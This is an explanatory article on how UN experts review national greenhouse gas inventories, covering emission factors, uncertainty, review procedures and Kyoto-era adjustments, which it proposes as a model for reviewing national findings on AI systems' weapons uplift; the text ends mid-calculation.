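# UN expert review of national greenhouse gas inventories as a model for reviewing national AI uplift assessments

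## How countries estimate their emissions, and what AI uplift findings are

Most countries report their greenhouse gas emissions to the United Nations, and experts from other countries review the reports. The reviewers compare a country's figures, and its account of how it produced them, with a method that governments have agreed to use. They do not measure emissions themselves. Some governments now assess how far an AI system could help a person build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If states ever sign an agreement on that subject, each will need a way to judge the others' assessments, and a similar review process might provide one. Whether it would work depends on how the information available to AI reviewers would compare with what climate reviewers have.

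### The national inventory

A national greenhouse gas inventory is a country's estimate of the greenhouse gases that human activity on its territory releases into the atmosphere or removes from it, broken down by source, gas and year. It covers seven gases or families of gases, including carbon dioxide (CO2), and five main sectors: energy, industrial processes and product use, agriculture, land use and forestry, and waste. The secretariat of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) trains the people who review inventories. Its course book, *General and cross-cutting issues of the GHG inventory review* (2023), says that a well-constructed inventory contains enough documentation for a reader to reconstruct the calculation behind each estimate.

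Most of the numbers do come from calculation. No country could put a sensor on every chimney, exhaust pipe and cow. The compilers instead take the amount of an activity that causes emissions (the activity data) and multiply it by the emissions that one unit of the activity causes (the emission factor):

emissions = activity data × emission factor

A few sources, such as landfills and stored manure, need more complex methods, but this equation underlies most of an inventory. The factors and the rules for using them come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. Countries must use the 2006 edition of its national inventory guidelines (the 2006 IPCC Guidelines).

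Suppose that households in an invented country burned 10,000 terajoules (TJ) of coal in one year. A terajoule is a unit of energy, and 10,000 of them correspond to roughly 390,000 tonnes of ordinary coal. The default factor that the IPCC gives for "other bituminous coal", the usual steam coal, is 94.6 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule. The estimate is therefore:

10,000 TJ × 94.6 t CO2/TJ = 946,000 t CO2, or 946 kilotonnes (kt)

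The factor is based on how much carbon the coal contains. This type of coal holds on average 25.8 kg of carbon per gigajoule, a thousandth of a terajoule. The IPCC assumes that all of the carbon burns to CO2. Every 12 kg of carbon makes 44 kg of CO2, so multiplying 25.8 by 44/12 gives 94.6 kg of CO2 per gigajoule, or 94.6 tonnes per terajoule.

In its volume on energy, the IPCC (2006) explains why such a simple method works for CO2. The amount released depends mainly on the carbon in the fuel and very little on the stove or boiler. An official who knows how much coal people burned, and what kind, can estimate the CO2 fairly well without visiting their homes. The same stoves also release methane and nitrous oxide, but those emissions depend heavily on the equipment and how people run it, so estimates based on an average factor have a large uncertainty.

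The estimate also depends on the kind of coal. If the households had burned lignite, a soft brown coal with a default factor of 101 tonnes per terajoule, the same 10,000 TJ would have produced 1,010 kt. If a report listed the fuel only as "coal", a reader could not tell which of the two figures was right.

Activity data usually come from national energy statistics, which governments collect for their own purposes and also send to the International Energy Agency or the UN. These statistics are generally good for coal, oil and gas but far weaker for firewood, much of which people gather or trade informally. If a country has no better information, the IPCC recommends assuming an error of up to 5 percent either way for fossil fuel statistics and up to 50 percent for biomass.

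### Tiers, key categories and uncertainty

The guidelines usually offer methods at three levels of detail, called tiers. Tier 1 combines readily available statistics with default factors, so any country should be able to use it. The 946 kt above is a tier 1 estimate. Tier 2 uses the same equation with a factor specific to the country. The government in the example could have a laboratory measure the carbon content of the coal on sale and use that result. Tier 3 uses detailed models and measurements and needs the most data. Higher tiers are generally more accurate, and they also give an outsider more to check, because a country's own factor needs evidence that a default does not.

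Countries lack the resources to use the best method for every category, so the guidelines direct their effort to the key categories. These are the sources and sinks (a sink, such as a growing forest, removes gas from the air) that significantly influence the inventory through their size, trend or uncertainty. To identify key categories by size, a country ranks its categories from largest to smallest and adds them in that order until the total reaches 95 percent of emissions. In a UNFCCC exercise for trainee reviewers, the category that lifts the total from 94.8 to 95.3 percent is the last one that counts as key. The 95 percent threshold comes from an evaluation of several inventories, which indicated that it would capture about 90 percent of their uncertainty. Developing countries that need the flexibility may stop at 85 percent.

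The guidelines generally call for tier 2 or tier 3 methods for key categories. A country that lacks the resources may use tier 1, but it must document why. Governments have some choice over which categories rank as key, because splitting one large source into many small ones can push all of them below the threshold. Countries must therefore disclose how they grouped their categories.

For each category a country reports a single figure, and it estimates the uncertainty separately. The usual form is a 95 percent confidence interval, for each category and for the inventory as a whole, as UNFCCC's *Uncertainty analysis in GHG inventories* (2025) sets out. In the coal example there are two sources of error. The fuel statistic carries the default 5 percent, or 500 TJ. The 95 percent interval for the emission factor runs from 89.5 to 99.7 tonnes per terajoule, about 5.4 percent either way. PBL,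 the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives the standard formula for combining them, in which A is the activity data, F the emission factor and s the error in each quantity:

s(E)² = s(A)² × F² + s(F)² × A²

In the example, the fuel statistic contributes 47 kt of possible error and the emission factor 51 kt. If the two errors are independent, they will sometimes cancel, so the combined error is about 70 kt rather than the full sum of 98 kt. The full estimate is 946 kt, with a range of about 876 to 1,016 kt.

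If the laboratory arrives at a national factor within the interval, 89.5 to 99.7, the IPCC regards it as consistent with the default. A value outside that range might still be right, but it would need explaining.

Many national statistics come without a formal measure of error, so compilers often rely on expert judgment to set these ranges, which the UNFCCC describes as inherently subjective. The UNFCCC also warns reviewers not to assume that different countries' uncertainty analyses are comparable. The ranges cover only the errors that compilers thought to include. If the households in the example bought a fifth of their coal from unlicensed traders who appear in no statistics, the true figure would be well above 1,016 kt, and compilers could not tell this from the calculation.

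### The five criteria

Inventories must meet five criteria, which the 2006 IPCC Guidelines define and the Paris rules adopt. The reviewers' course illustrates each criterion with a mistake a reviewer might find.

| Criterion | What it requires | A failure from the course |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can understand how the country compiled the inventory | The country gives no source for the amount of solid fuel its cement industry used |
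| Accuracy | The estimates are neither too high nor too low, so far as can be judged | The country applies an emission factor for cool climates to farmland that lies mostly in warmer zones |
| Completeness | The inventory covers all relevant sources, sinks and gases across the whole territory, and explains any gaps | The country leaves out nitrous oxide from pig manure in one year |
| Consistency | Differences between years reflect real changes in emissions | The country uses a basic method for lead production up to 2000 and a more detailed one afterwards |
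| Comparability | The country uses the same categories and tables as other countries | The country reports all emissions from iron and steel under energy, including those that belong under industrial processes |

To keep its estimates consistent over time, a country that improves a method must normally recalculate all earlier years too, back to the start of the series, which is 1990 for most countries. If the country in the example adopted its own coal factor for the latest year alone, the change of factor would look like a change in emissions.

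Accuracy has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because for most sources in an inventory nobody has a true figure to compare the estimate with. Under an earlier edition of the guidance, published by the IPCC in 2000, an accurate estimate is a bona fide one, free of any bias that the compilers could have identified and removed. The glossary in IPCC (2019), a later update, refers to true emissions but keeps the qualification "so far as can be judged". The country with the unlicensed coal traders could therefore meet the criterion and still be wrong by a fifth, as long as nobody had reason to suspect the trade.

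This lets a reviewer assess accuracy from documents, which should show whether the country chose a suitable emission factor, used the best statistics it had and corrected the biases it knew of. However, a favourable review certifies the quality of the work and gives only indirect assurance that the estimate matches actual emissions.

### Why a common method lets outsiders judge a report

A reviewer can check the figure of 946 kt without a site visit, but needs more than the figure itself. If the report also gives the 10,000 TJ, the emission factor and the type of coal, the reviewer can repeat the multiplication. The reviewer can also check in the 2006 IPCC Guidelines whether 94.6 is the factor for that coal, and whether a source of that size should have had a tier 2 method. If every other country fills in the same line of the same table, the reviewer can see whether this country's entry is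 unusual.

Countries enter their data in 49 common tables, most of which they fill in separately for each year of the series, and explain their methods in an accompanying document. Every cell that applies to the country must contain either a number or a standard code that explains why there is none, for example that the activity does not occur in the country or that the country did not estimate it. The UNFCCC considers that it would be almost impossible to review an inventory below the level of the national total without common categories and definitions.

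Some of the common rules are meant to make inventories consistent more than precise. When a driver buys fuel in one country and burns it in the next, the country that sold the fuel reports the emissions. The IPCC chose this rule because countries have data on fuel sales but mostly lack data on fuel carried across borders in tanks, and because it stops two countries from counting the same litre. The rule assigns some emissions to the wrong country, but it treats every country the same way, and a reviewer can tell at once whether a country has followed it.

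The method's authority also rests on how it was developed. According to the IPCC's *Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines* (2006), the UNFCCC invited the panel to write the 2006 edition as an update to methods that countries had agreed on a decade earlier. Experts and governments reviewed the drafts twice and, by the IPCC's count, submitted more than 6,000 comments before the panel accepted the text in April 2006. The default values for fuels draw on the inventories of more than 33 developed countries and on two international databases. Scientists still criticise particular methods, but a reviewer who questions a country's coal factor can cite a text that governments examined and accepted, which carries much more weight than a personal opinion.

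### The three climate treaties

Three treaties created the reporting duties. Under the 1992 Framework Convention, all parties committed to publishing inventories using comparable methods, but only the developed countries listed in its Annex I had to submit one every year. Developing countries included theirs in broader, less frequent reports. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then set binding emissions limits for most developed countries, whose annual inventories were used to check whether they had stayed within those limits. The 2015 Paris Agreement required all parties to report regularly. Each party submits an inventory as part of a biennial transparency report, which covers its emissions and climate action every two years, and the first of these was due by the end of 2024. UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories* notes that the least developed countries and small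 island states may report at their discretion, and that Annex I countries still submit an inventory every year.

### Uplift and uplift findings

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's or group's ability to do a harmful task. In an invented example, 100 people with no special training use textbooks and the internet to attempt a laboratory exercise that stands in for one step in making a biological weapon, and 10 complete it. When 100 similar people can also consult an AI system, 15 complete it. The uplift is five percentage points, or a success rate 1.5 times as high.

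Uplift depends on what people could do without the AI system. A system may give alarming answers about pathogens but provide little uplift if its users could have found the same answers in a library. It may also provide substantial uplift without revealing any secrets, by identifying a beginner's mistakes and explaining how to correct them. A test of the system's knowledge may therefore provide evidence of uplift, but it does not measure it. Uplift is also specific to a group of people and a task, so the same system might help a novice greatly and a professional chemist hardly at all.

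An uplift finding is a national authority's conclusion on whether an AI system gives uplift above a stated threshold, so it contains both an estimate and a verdict. Suppose a government sets its threshold at a doubling of the success rate. The system in the example multiplies the success rate by one and a half, so the authority finds that it does not give uplift above the threshold. If the government had set the threshold at an increase of three percentage points, the same test would have led to the opposite finding. An inventory reports quantities without a verdict of this kind, and the comparison with a target comes afterwards.

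If a group of states agreed to forbid AI systems that give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, somebody would have to decide which systems those were. The obvious candidate is the government of the country where the developer is based, since it has the legal power to demand access. But that government also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding, because the developer may be an important taxpayer and the armed forces may want the system for themselves. Other states would therefore want to review its findings, especially since the harm could fall anywhere. People in other countries can use the system over a network or obtain a copy of it.

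An authority acting in good faith can still get a finding wrong. If it has few specialists, it might test a system poorly and report no uplift, and on paper its conclusion would look the same as one based on thorough testing. A government could also exaggerate the uplift from a foreign competitor's system to keep it off the market. The climate rules ask for estimates that are neither too high nor too low, and an AI agreement would have reason to ask for the same.

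Few states could test every AI system themselves, though that would be the most direct remedy. Developers and their governments may refuse to give an unreleased system to a foreign power, and good tests of weapons-related tasks require rare expertise and produce results that are themselves dangerous. Reviewing the documents behind a finding would require much less access, and states with no AI industry could take part. It could also let a government that had done its work properly demonstrate this to others who had no reason to take its word.

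All of this is still hypothetical because, as far as is publicly known, no treaty in force in early October 2026 requires states to make uplift findings, report them to other states or submit them to review.

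## How reviewers check an emissions report without measuring emissions

When a country submits its biennial transparency report, a team of international experts reviews the inventory in it. The UNFCCC secretariat's handbook for these reviewers describes the process from choosing the team to publishing the result. The handbook is non-binding guidance. The secretariat acknowledges in it that teams do not always finish their reports on schedule.

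### The review team

Each team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They coordinate the work and check every question before it goes to the country under review. At least one generalist examines matters that affect the whole inventory, such as uncertainty and quality control. Sector experts cover energy, industrial processes, agriculture, land use and waste. A secretariat official, the technical review officer, manages the schedule and communication with the country, but the experts are responsible for the findings.

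Governments and intergovernmental organisations nominate the experts. The secretariat chooses from this pool and tries to balance regions, men and women, and developed and developing countries. New reviewers must first pass three examinations: one on the Paris review as a whole, one on general inventory questions and one on their own sector.

Every expert also signs an agreement, which appears in full in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025). Experts agree to act in a personal capacity, so a civil servant on the team does not represent a government. They must declare any conflict of interest, such as having helped to prepare the report under review, and the secretariat then assigns them to another team. If a conflict emerges after the review has begun and the secretariat cannot reassign the expert, the expert may stay on the team but may not see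 confidential information. This rule is lenient because most findings do not depend on confidential information. Experts may not disclose the team's findings or any unpublished material. The secretariat removes anyone who breaks the agreement and bars them from future reviews.

### From the first questions to the published report

According to UNFCCC's *BTR Review Training* (2023), the secretariat forms the team at least ten weeks before the "review week", when all the experts work on the review together. The country can replace its report until about eight weeks before that week. The team treats anything that arrives later as extra information and does not formally review it.

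The experts start work six to eight weeks ahead, using checklists that follow the Paris reporting rules provision by provision. A reviewer who finds that the report does not fully meet a provision must raise a question with the country. The report may be in any of the six official UN languages, so some experts have to rely on machine translation or colleagues who can read the original.

The preliminary questions normally go to the country at least four weeks before the review week. The compilers need this time to find old files and consult the agencies that supplied the data. Meanwhile, the experts start drafting the parts of their report that need no clarification.

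During the first two or three days of the review week, the experts study the answers and send follow-up questions. They should raise new subjects only in exceptional cases. When they are in the same place, they usually meet at the end of each day to discuss what they have found, and the UNFCCC encourages them to be critical of one another's findings. By the end of the week, the team must have a complete first draft and a list of draft findings for the country. The country has two weeks to comment on the list.

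The lead reviewers and the review officer check the draft report, and a second secretariat official then checks its quality separately. The country receives the draft within two months of the review week and has one month to comment, or up to three if it is a developing country that needs the time. The team answers each comment in writing and explains why it rejects any. It tries to agree the text with the country but does not need the country's consent. If they still disagree, the country may add its own information in a separate chapter. The team completes the final version within a month of receiving the comments, and the secretariat publishes it online. On this timetable, a review takes about six and a half months from when the team is chosen, or about eight and a half if a developing country takes the full three months to comment. Under the rules, teams should make every effort to finish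 within twelve months.

The published report has a short main part and a detailed addendum. Each finding in the addendum has three paragraphs, which describe the problem, the country's response with the team's view of it, and what the country should do. The team makes a recommendation if the country has missed a mandatory requirement, but can only offer an "encouragement" if the requirement is optional. It leaves trivial errors out of the report and may mention them to the country informally. The questions and answers remain private, so outsiders see only the team's conclusions and a summary of the country's responses.

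### Desk, centralized and in-country reviews

The procedure is much the same wherever the experts work, but the location affects how much they can examine.

| | Desk review | Centralized review | In-country review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the experts work | At home or in their own offices | Together, usually in Bonn | In the country under review |
| Countries per team | One or two | Three or four | One |
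| Contact with the country | In writing, with video calls if needed | In writing, with video calls if needed | Face to face and in writing |
| Coverage | Mainly recalculated categories and earlier findings | All categories, as far as time allows | All categories, as far as time allows |
| Additional evidence | Documents the country sends | Documents the country sends | Calculation files, archives, staff interviews and confidential data that stay in the country |

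A desk review suits experienced reviewers and a country whose inventory has changed little. A centralized review lets experts from different sectors work through shared problems together. For example, the energy and industry experts can check that a steelworks appears in exactly one of their sectors.

An in-country review gives the team the best access to evidence, because an expert can go through the spreadsheet with the person who made the estimate. These conversations take up most of the week, so experts who have not studied the report beforehand will have little time to study it during the visit. If a team reviewing from outside the country finds serious problems, it can recommend an in-country review for the country's next report.

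In the years between biennial reports, the secretariat checks developed countries' annual inventories without an expert team. It calls this a simplified review, and the next expert team follows up on the results.

### Gaps in the tables

Reviewers check whether anything is missing. Each cell in the common tables must contain a number or a code, so gaps are easy to find. Reviewers must decide whether each code is justified.

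| Code | What it means | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| NO | The activity does not occur in the country | Whether there is good reason to think that it does |
| NE | The country has not estimated the emissions | Whether the IPCC provides a method, and whether the source is small enough to leave out |
| NA | The activity occurs but does not emit this gas | Whether the IPCC nevertheless gives an emission factor for it |
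| IE | The country includes the emissions in another category | Whether they are really there |
| C | The figure is confidential | Whether the sector or national total includes it |
| FX | A developing country is using one of the flexibilities in the Paris rules | Whether it names the rule, the constraint it faces and a date for improvement |

A claim that something does not occur can be hard to prove. The UNFCCC therefore advises reviewers to focus on claims they have a specific reason to doubt, for instance when a country reports no emissions from a product that developed countries generally use.

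A country may leave out a source if it is very small. The limit for each gas in each category is 0.05 percent of national emissions (excluding land use) or 500 kt of CO2 equivalent, whichever is lower. All such omissions together must stay below 0.1 percent of national emissions, which prevents a country from leaving out a large amount by splitting it into many small pieces. A country that emits 200 million tonnes a year could omit a source of up to 100 kt if all its omissions added up to less than 200 kt. Developing countries that need the flexibility have limits twice as high.

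### Recalculated years and breaks in the series

Countries revise their earlier figures when they improve a method, and reviewers can investigate each revision. A program called the Comparison tool shows every change between two versions of an inventory, in absolute terms and as a percentage. Reviewers can filter out categories that changed by 2 percent or less. If a country reported 946 kt for household coal in one report and 722 kt for the same year in the next, the tool would show a fall of 24 percent.

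The team then asks why the figure changed. A recalculation is meant to make the inventory more accurate or more complete, and the country has to explain how the recalculation does this and affects the trend. The team also checks that the country has applied the change to every earlier year.

Reviewers also look for sudden jumps. They can plot any figure over time using the Locator, a database of all the figures that countries have entered in the common tables. A jump might reflect a real event, such as the closure of a large factory, or a change of method or data source. A country that uses two methods in one series must justify this or join the two parts with a technique from the IPCC Guidelines. Unusual data are acceptable if the country treats them consistently. For example, some countries collect certain statistics for a financial year that runs from April to March, which is allowed if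 they do so throughout the series and say so.

### How a low coal figure comes to light

Suppose now that the country in the coal example reports 722 kt of CO2 from the 10,000 TJ of solid fuel that its households burned, although the default factor for ordinary steam coal would give 946 kt. The reviewer divides the reported emissions by the reported activity data:

722,000 t CO2 ÷ 10,000 TJ = 72.2 t CO2/TJ

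The result is the implied emission factor, the average rate at which emissions must have occurred for the country's two figures to be consistent, whatever factors the compilers say they used. The common tables calculate it automatically. In this country, it ranges from 72.2 to 75.3 over the whole series.

The value is below the default of 94.6 and well below 89.5, the bottom of the IPCC's range for that coal. Lignite would not explain the low value, because its default factor is higher, at 101. The reviewer can also see in the Locator that other countries report higher values for the same category.

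The Statistical Outlier Detection Tool helps reviewers find such cases by searching the tables for values that change sharply from one year to the next or over the whole series, fall outside the IPCC's default range, or differ from those of other countries. The coal factor would pass a test for sudden changes, since it is low in every year, but the comparisons with the default range and with other countries should pick it up. The tool can also sort the results by the importance of the category, so that the team deals with large sources first. A flagged value may still be correct, since a country's fuel may actually be unusual. The UNFCCC warns that such statistics are difficult to interpret and should only be a starting point.

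An estimate can be wrong even when its implied emission factor is normal. In the earlier example, households buy a fifth of their coal from unlicensed traders. If the statistics miss this coal, the activity data and the emissions are both too low by the same proportion, and the ratio between them stays at 94.6. To detect the missing coal, a reviewer would need another source, such as figures from the International Energy Agency, and even these might come from the same national statistics.

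### How the team asks about it

The UNFCCC uses this same coal factor to teach reviewers how to write questions. In its example of a badly phrased question, the reviewer tells the country that its emission factor for solid fuels in households is lower than other countries' factors and adds, "Please explain why."

The question wrongly calls the category "households" instead of "residential stationary combustion", the term used in the tables, and does not identify the gas or the years. It also asks the country to explain why it differs from other countries, although its compilers are not required to know what others use. The reviewer should treat the difference as a sign of a possible problem and ask about the country's own data.

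In the well-phrased version, the reviewer identifies the gas, the category and the years, gives the range of 72.2 to 75.3 and says that other countries report higher values. The reviewer then asks which fuels the country included under solid fuels, which emission factors it used, where those factors came from and how much of each fuel it burned in one particular year.

These questions cover the two likely explanations, an unusual mix of fuels and unusual emission factors, and ask for the data that would distinguish between them. The country can then settle the matter in one reply. A vague question could use up several days of the review week on clarification.

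Reviewers should also not suggest in a question what they expect to recommend, or demand anything that the rules do not require. In one of the handbook's bad examples, the reviewer asks why the country did not attach its quality control plan as an annex. The rules require countries to report on the plan, but not to put it in an annex. It would be better to cite the requirement, say that the team could not find the information, and ask for the plan or a summary.

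### Which answers would settle the matter

The UNFCCC does not supply the country's answer, so the following ones are invented. Suppose first that the country replies that its "solid fuels" include town gas, which a gasworks makes from coal and pipes to homes. Households burned 5,000 TJ of steam coal at the default factor of 94.6 and 5,000 TJ of gas at 49.8 tonnes per terajoule, a figure based on the gasworks' own analyses. The reviewer can check the sum:

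(5,000 × 94.6) + (5,000 × 49.8) = 473,000 + 249,000 = 722,000 t CO2

If the country also supplies the analyses and the fuel statistics, this answer explains the low value. Small changes in the mix could also explain the variation between 72.2 and 75.3. The team would still have reason to recommend that the country include the breakdown in its next report, because readers of the current one can't know about the gas.

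The country might instead find that its compilers had used a factor meant for an oil product. This would also settle the question, but it would show that the estimate was wrong. In that case, all the fuel was steam coal, and the estimate should have been 946 kt, which is 224 kt more than the country reported. The country would need to correct its estimates for every year in the series.

The country might also answer that its coal contains unusually little carbon. A factor of 72.2 corresponds to 19.7 kg of carbon per gigajoule, compared with the usual 25.8. The country would need strong evidence for such a large difference, beyond a statement that it uses "a national factor". The reviewer would want to know who tested the coal, how many samples they took and whether the samples represented all the coal on sale.

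The country could also claim that some of the carbon remained in the ash. Lowering the factor from 94.6 to 72.2 would require almost 24 percent of the carbon to stay unburned, whereas the IPCC's default assumes that all of it burns. The country would need measurements to support this claim too.

Some replies would not justify the emission factor even if they were true. The country might say that its households have very efficient stoves. An efficient stove burns fewer terajoules to heat a room, but the CO2 from each terajoule still depends on the fuel. The country also could not justify the factor by saying that it had used it for years or that earlier reviewers had not objected. If the country promised to look into the problem, the team would acknowledge the plan in its report and still make the recommendation.

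If the country gave no satisfactory answer, the team would record that the factor was unusually low and that the country had not justified it, and would recommend that the country document or correct it. The 722 kt figure would stay in the inventory, because the Paris rules, unlike those of the Kyoto Protocol, do not let reviewers substitute their own estimate.

### Repeating the calculation

Reviewers try to reproduce an estimate from the information in the report. If they cannot, they ask for what is missing. The handbook gives the example of compost, which releases nitrous oxide. One table gives the emission factor per tonne of wet waste, and another gives the implied factor per kilogram of dry matter. The reviewer cannot tell whether the two figures agree without knowing how much water the waste contains. With invented numbers, a factor of 0.24 kg per tonne of wet waste would equal 0.6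 g per kilogram of dry matter if the waste was 40 percent dry matter. The reviewer therefore asks for the dry-matter content and the types of waste in each category.

A second calculation can check the estimate for a whole sector. Countries normally estimate CO2 from fuel by adding up the amounts that power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burned. They should also make an estimate from the country's total fuel supply, a method the IPCC calls the reference approach. If the two results differ, the country has to explain the gap. The comparison can reveal fuel that no category includes, although fuel that never appears in the supply statistics will be missing from both estimates.

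Other checks depend on the sector. For road transport, a reviewer can ask whether the country has compared fuel sales with the distance vehicles travelled. Sales figures can mislead if people put subsidised heating oil in their vehicles. For a steelworks, the reviewer may ask for a carbon balance, which compares the carbon entering the plant with the carbon leaving it. The generalist can compare the total in the uncertainty analysis with the national total, since a difference suggests something is missing from the analysis.

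In each of these methods, reviewers look for disagreements between figures that should match, so they don't need to take any measurements. The methods are most effective when the figures come from different sources.

### Models that the team cannot run

A tier 3 estimate may come from a complex computer model, such as one that simulates how carbon moves through a country's soils. Reviewers don't have time to run the model, and they usually lack the means. The UNFCCC tells them to check that its inputs, parameters and outputs are well documented, accurate and consistent over time. It also says that judging a country's decision to use a model is not their job, and that they should not spend so long on models that their review of the rest of the inventory suffers.

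If the documentation is incomplete, the reviewer asks for the rest before the review week. The country should explain why it chose the model, the model's main equations and assumptions, and the conditions it was built for. If the compilers adapted a model from elsewhere, they should describe their changes. The country should also report how it set the parameters and how well the results matched data not used to build the model. A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the result most, so a reviewer with little time can concentrate on those.

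The reviewer can also compare a model's result with a simple tier 1 estimate. The UNFCCC suggests checking whether the result lies within the tier 1 estimate's uncertainty range and whether the model's uncertainty is smaller than the tier 1 estimate's. In a hypothetical example, the tier 1 estimate of methane from a country's cattle is 100 kt, give or take 40 percent (60 to 140 kt). The country's model gives 80 kt, give or take 15 percent, which passes both checks. A result of 50 kt would fail the first check, and the reviewer would ask the country to explain the difference.

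A model can fail a test and still be accurate, because the country's cattle might differ from the average animal behind the default factor. A model can also have a larger stated uncertainty than the simple method and still be more reliable, because its uncertainty estimate may include sources of error that the simple method ignores. The first test is also easy to pass when the tier 1 range is wide. In the cattle example, the model could underestimate emissions by a third and stay within the range. The comparison can expose gross errors, but evidence that the model is accurate has to come from the tests against independent data.

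Reviewers can best evaluate a model during an in-country review, because the people who run it can show the team what they did. If a recent in-country review examined the model thoroughly, a later team working remotely may decide not to evaluate it again. For the earlier reviews under the Convention and the Kyoto Protocol, the UNFCCC offered reviewers a separate course on complex models.

### Confidential data

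Some of the data behind an inventory are commercial or military secrets. If only one factory in a country makes a certain chemical, publishing the factory's output would reveal its owner's business to competitors. The country may then hide the figure by combining it with others. The country alone decides what is confidential, though it should give a reason, such as a national law.

A reviewer can ask to see the data, but the country may refuse. It could instead provide an index that shows how production changed over time without revealing the quantities. If the index rose by 10 percent and reported emissions rose by 40 percent, the reviewer would know to ask for an explanation. But an index doesn't show whether the overall level is right, so it only partly replaces the data.

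When a country does share confidential data, only people who need it for their work may access it. On the review team, that is the expert for the sector concerned. The UNFCCC secretariat records that it has received the data and stores it in an encrypted system. The experts may not keep copies, and their duty of secrecy continues after the review. The published report must not contain the data, so its readers have to trust the expert's conclusion. If an outsider asks for the data after 20 years, the secretariat will seek the country's consent before releasing it.

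During an in-country review, the expert can read confidential data under the supervision of the country's officials, who apply their own security rules, so the data do not have to leave the building. The team may write a summary of the discussion for its records as long as the summary does not disclose the data.

### Old recommendations and the national system

Each review also examines what the country has done since the last one. The team classifies every earlier recommendation as resolved, not resolved or "addressing", which means the country has made enough progress but has not finished. The team must ask the country before concluding that nothing has happened.

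The handbook also gives a bad and a better way to ask about a recommendation that a country hasn't carried out. In its example, an earlier team recommended a tier 2 method for methane from cattle, but the country still uses tier 1. In the bad version, the reviewer complains that nothing has changed in two years and asks, "When will you move to tier 2?", which assumes that the country has no good reason for the delay. In the better version, the reviewer cites the earlier recommendation, asks what progress the country has made and invites it to describe any lack of data, expertise or money. The answer may show that the country needs help, which the team can record as a capacity-building need if it is a developing country.

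Under the older rules for developed countries, when a country had left a significant problem unaddressed through three successive reviews, reviewers included a prominent paragraph in their report stating how many times they had raised it. The secretariat has not yet settled the equivalent procedure for the second round of biennial reports under the Paris Agreement.

The generalist also reviews the national system, which the Paris rules call national inventory arrangements. The country must name the body responsible for the inventory and describe how it prepares the estimates, archives the information and approves the final version. The reviewer assesses whether this description is complete and clear, not whether the arrangements are good enough. A country could therefore describe a weak system accurately and still meet the requirement.

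The rest of the inventory can still provide evidence of how well the system works. One wrong emission factor might be a slip, but errors in several sectors, or repeated disagreements between the text and the tables, may result from poor quality control or a shortage of staff. The generalist looks for such patterns across the team's findings and raises them with the country. During an in-country review, the generalist can also interview the compilers and ask to see completed checklists and records of internal reviews, which show whether staff carried out the checks described in the report.

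## How reviewers replaced figures they rejected under the Kyoto Protocol

Article 5, paragraph 2, of the Kyoto Protocol allowed reviewers who rejected a country's figure to replace it with their own conservative estimate, called an adjustment.

The Protocol needed this power because inventories were used both to set a country's emissions limit and to check whether the country had kept to it. For most developed countries, the limit for 2008–2012 was five times a percentage of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A country could therefore benefit from overestimating its base-year emissions, which would make its limit too generous, or from underestimating its emissions in 2008–2012.

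The parties to the Protocol settled the rules for adjustments at their first meeting, in Montreal in 2005. The text, decision 20/CMP.1, appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006).

### Grounds and timetable

A team could make an adjustment only if a figure was missing or the country had not followed the common method, which was then set out in the 1996 edition of the IPCC Guidelines and the IPCC's later guidance on good practice. An unusual figure was not enough by itself. But the team was supposed to start the adjustment procedure if the country's explanation was too unclear for the team to judge the figure, so a correct estimate could be replaced because the country had failed to document it. If the country had only put emissions in the wrong category and the total was right, the team made a recommendation instead of an adjustment.

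The team had to send the country a list of problems within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date and mark those that would need an adjustment. A draft revision of UNFCCC's *Guidelines for review under Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol*, for the second Kyoto period, also required reviewers to advise the country on how to correct the problems. The country had six weeks to reply and could send revised estimates if the team asked for them. A country that fixed a problem at this stage avoided the adjustment.

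If the problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate the substitute figure, in consultation with the country, and write its draft report. The country then had four weeks to accept the adjustment or reject it with reasons. The Compliance Committee, which dealt with breaches of the Protocol, settled any disagreement.

A country could later replace an adjustment for a target year by submitting a better estimate that a review team accepted. Its last chance to do this was when it submitted its inventory for 2012. An adjustment to the base year became permanent once the country's limit had been set.

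### Where the substitute came from

The team replaced as little as possible. If only the emission factor was wrong, it kept the country's activity data and changed the factor. Where it could, it used other national data that had not caused the problem, and otherwise it used international sources such as the International Energy Agency. The UNFCCC told teams to keep the calculation simple and not to spend much time searching for national data that the country had not supplied, which left the country to find better evidence.

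If the team had to replace a whole estimate, it chose from five methods, normally in this order:

| Method | How it might work for household coal |
|---|---|
| IPCC tier 1 | Multiply the coal burned by the default emission factor |
| Extrapolation | Continue the trend in the country's own estimates for other years |
| Extrapolation with a related statistic | Continue the trend in line with, for example, population |
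| Correlation within the inventory | Estimate the stoves' methane from their CO2 |
| Average from similar countries | Multiply other countries' emissions per person by this country's population |

Extrapolation was the better choice if the country had a sound series of estimates with no more than two years missing. For the last method, the team could use data only from countries whose figures for that category had passed review without an adjustment. If none of the five methods was suitable, the team could use another but had to justify the choice in its report.

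### Why the substitute was unfavourable

The team then multiplied its result by a conservativeness factor, which moved the figure in the direction that was worse for the country. The more uncertain the quantity, the further the figure moved:

| Uncertainty of the quantity | Factor for base-year emissions | Factor for target-year emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10%, up to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
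| Over 30%, up to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Over 50%, up to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

A lower base-year emissions figure gave the country a tighter limit, and a higher target-year figure used up more of that limit. For removals, such as the carbon a growing forest absorbs, the factors raised the base-year figure and lowered the target-year figure.

Most of the factors are based on the IPCC's uncertainty ranges, and some on expert judgment. For a target year, the factor moves the estimate to about the 75th percentile of the range. If the range is right, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that the true figure is lower than the substitute. In the remaining quarter of cases, the substitute would still be too favourable to the country.

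In the coal example, the country reported 722 kt, and the default emission factor gives 946 kt. (Kyoto teams worked from the 1996 guidelines, but the example keeps the 2006 factor for simplicity.) If the country could not justify its own factor in a target year, a Kyoto team would have started from the 946 kt. The CO2 factor for household fuel falls in the lowest uncertainty band, so the team would have multiplied by 1.02:

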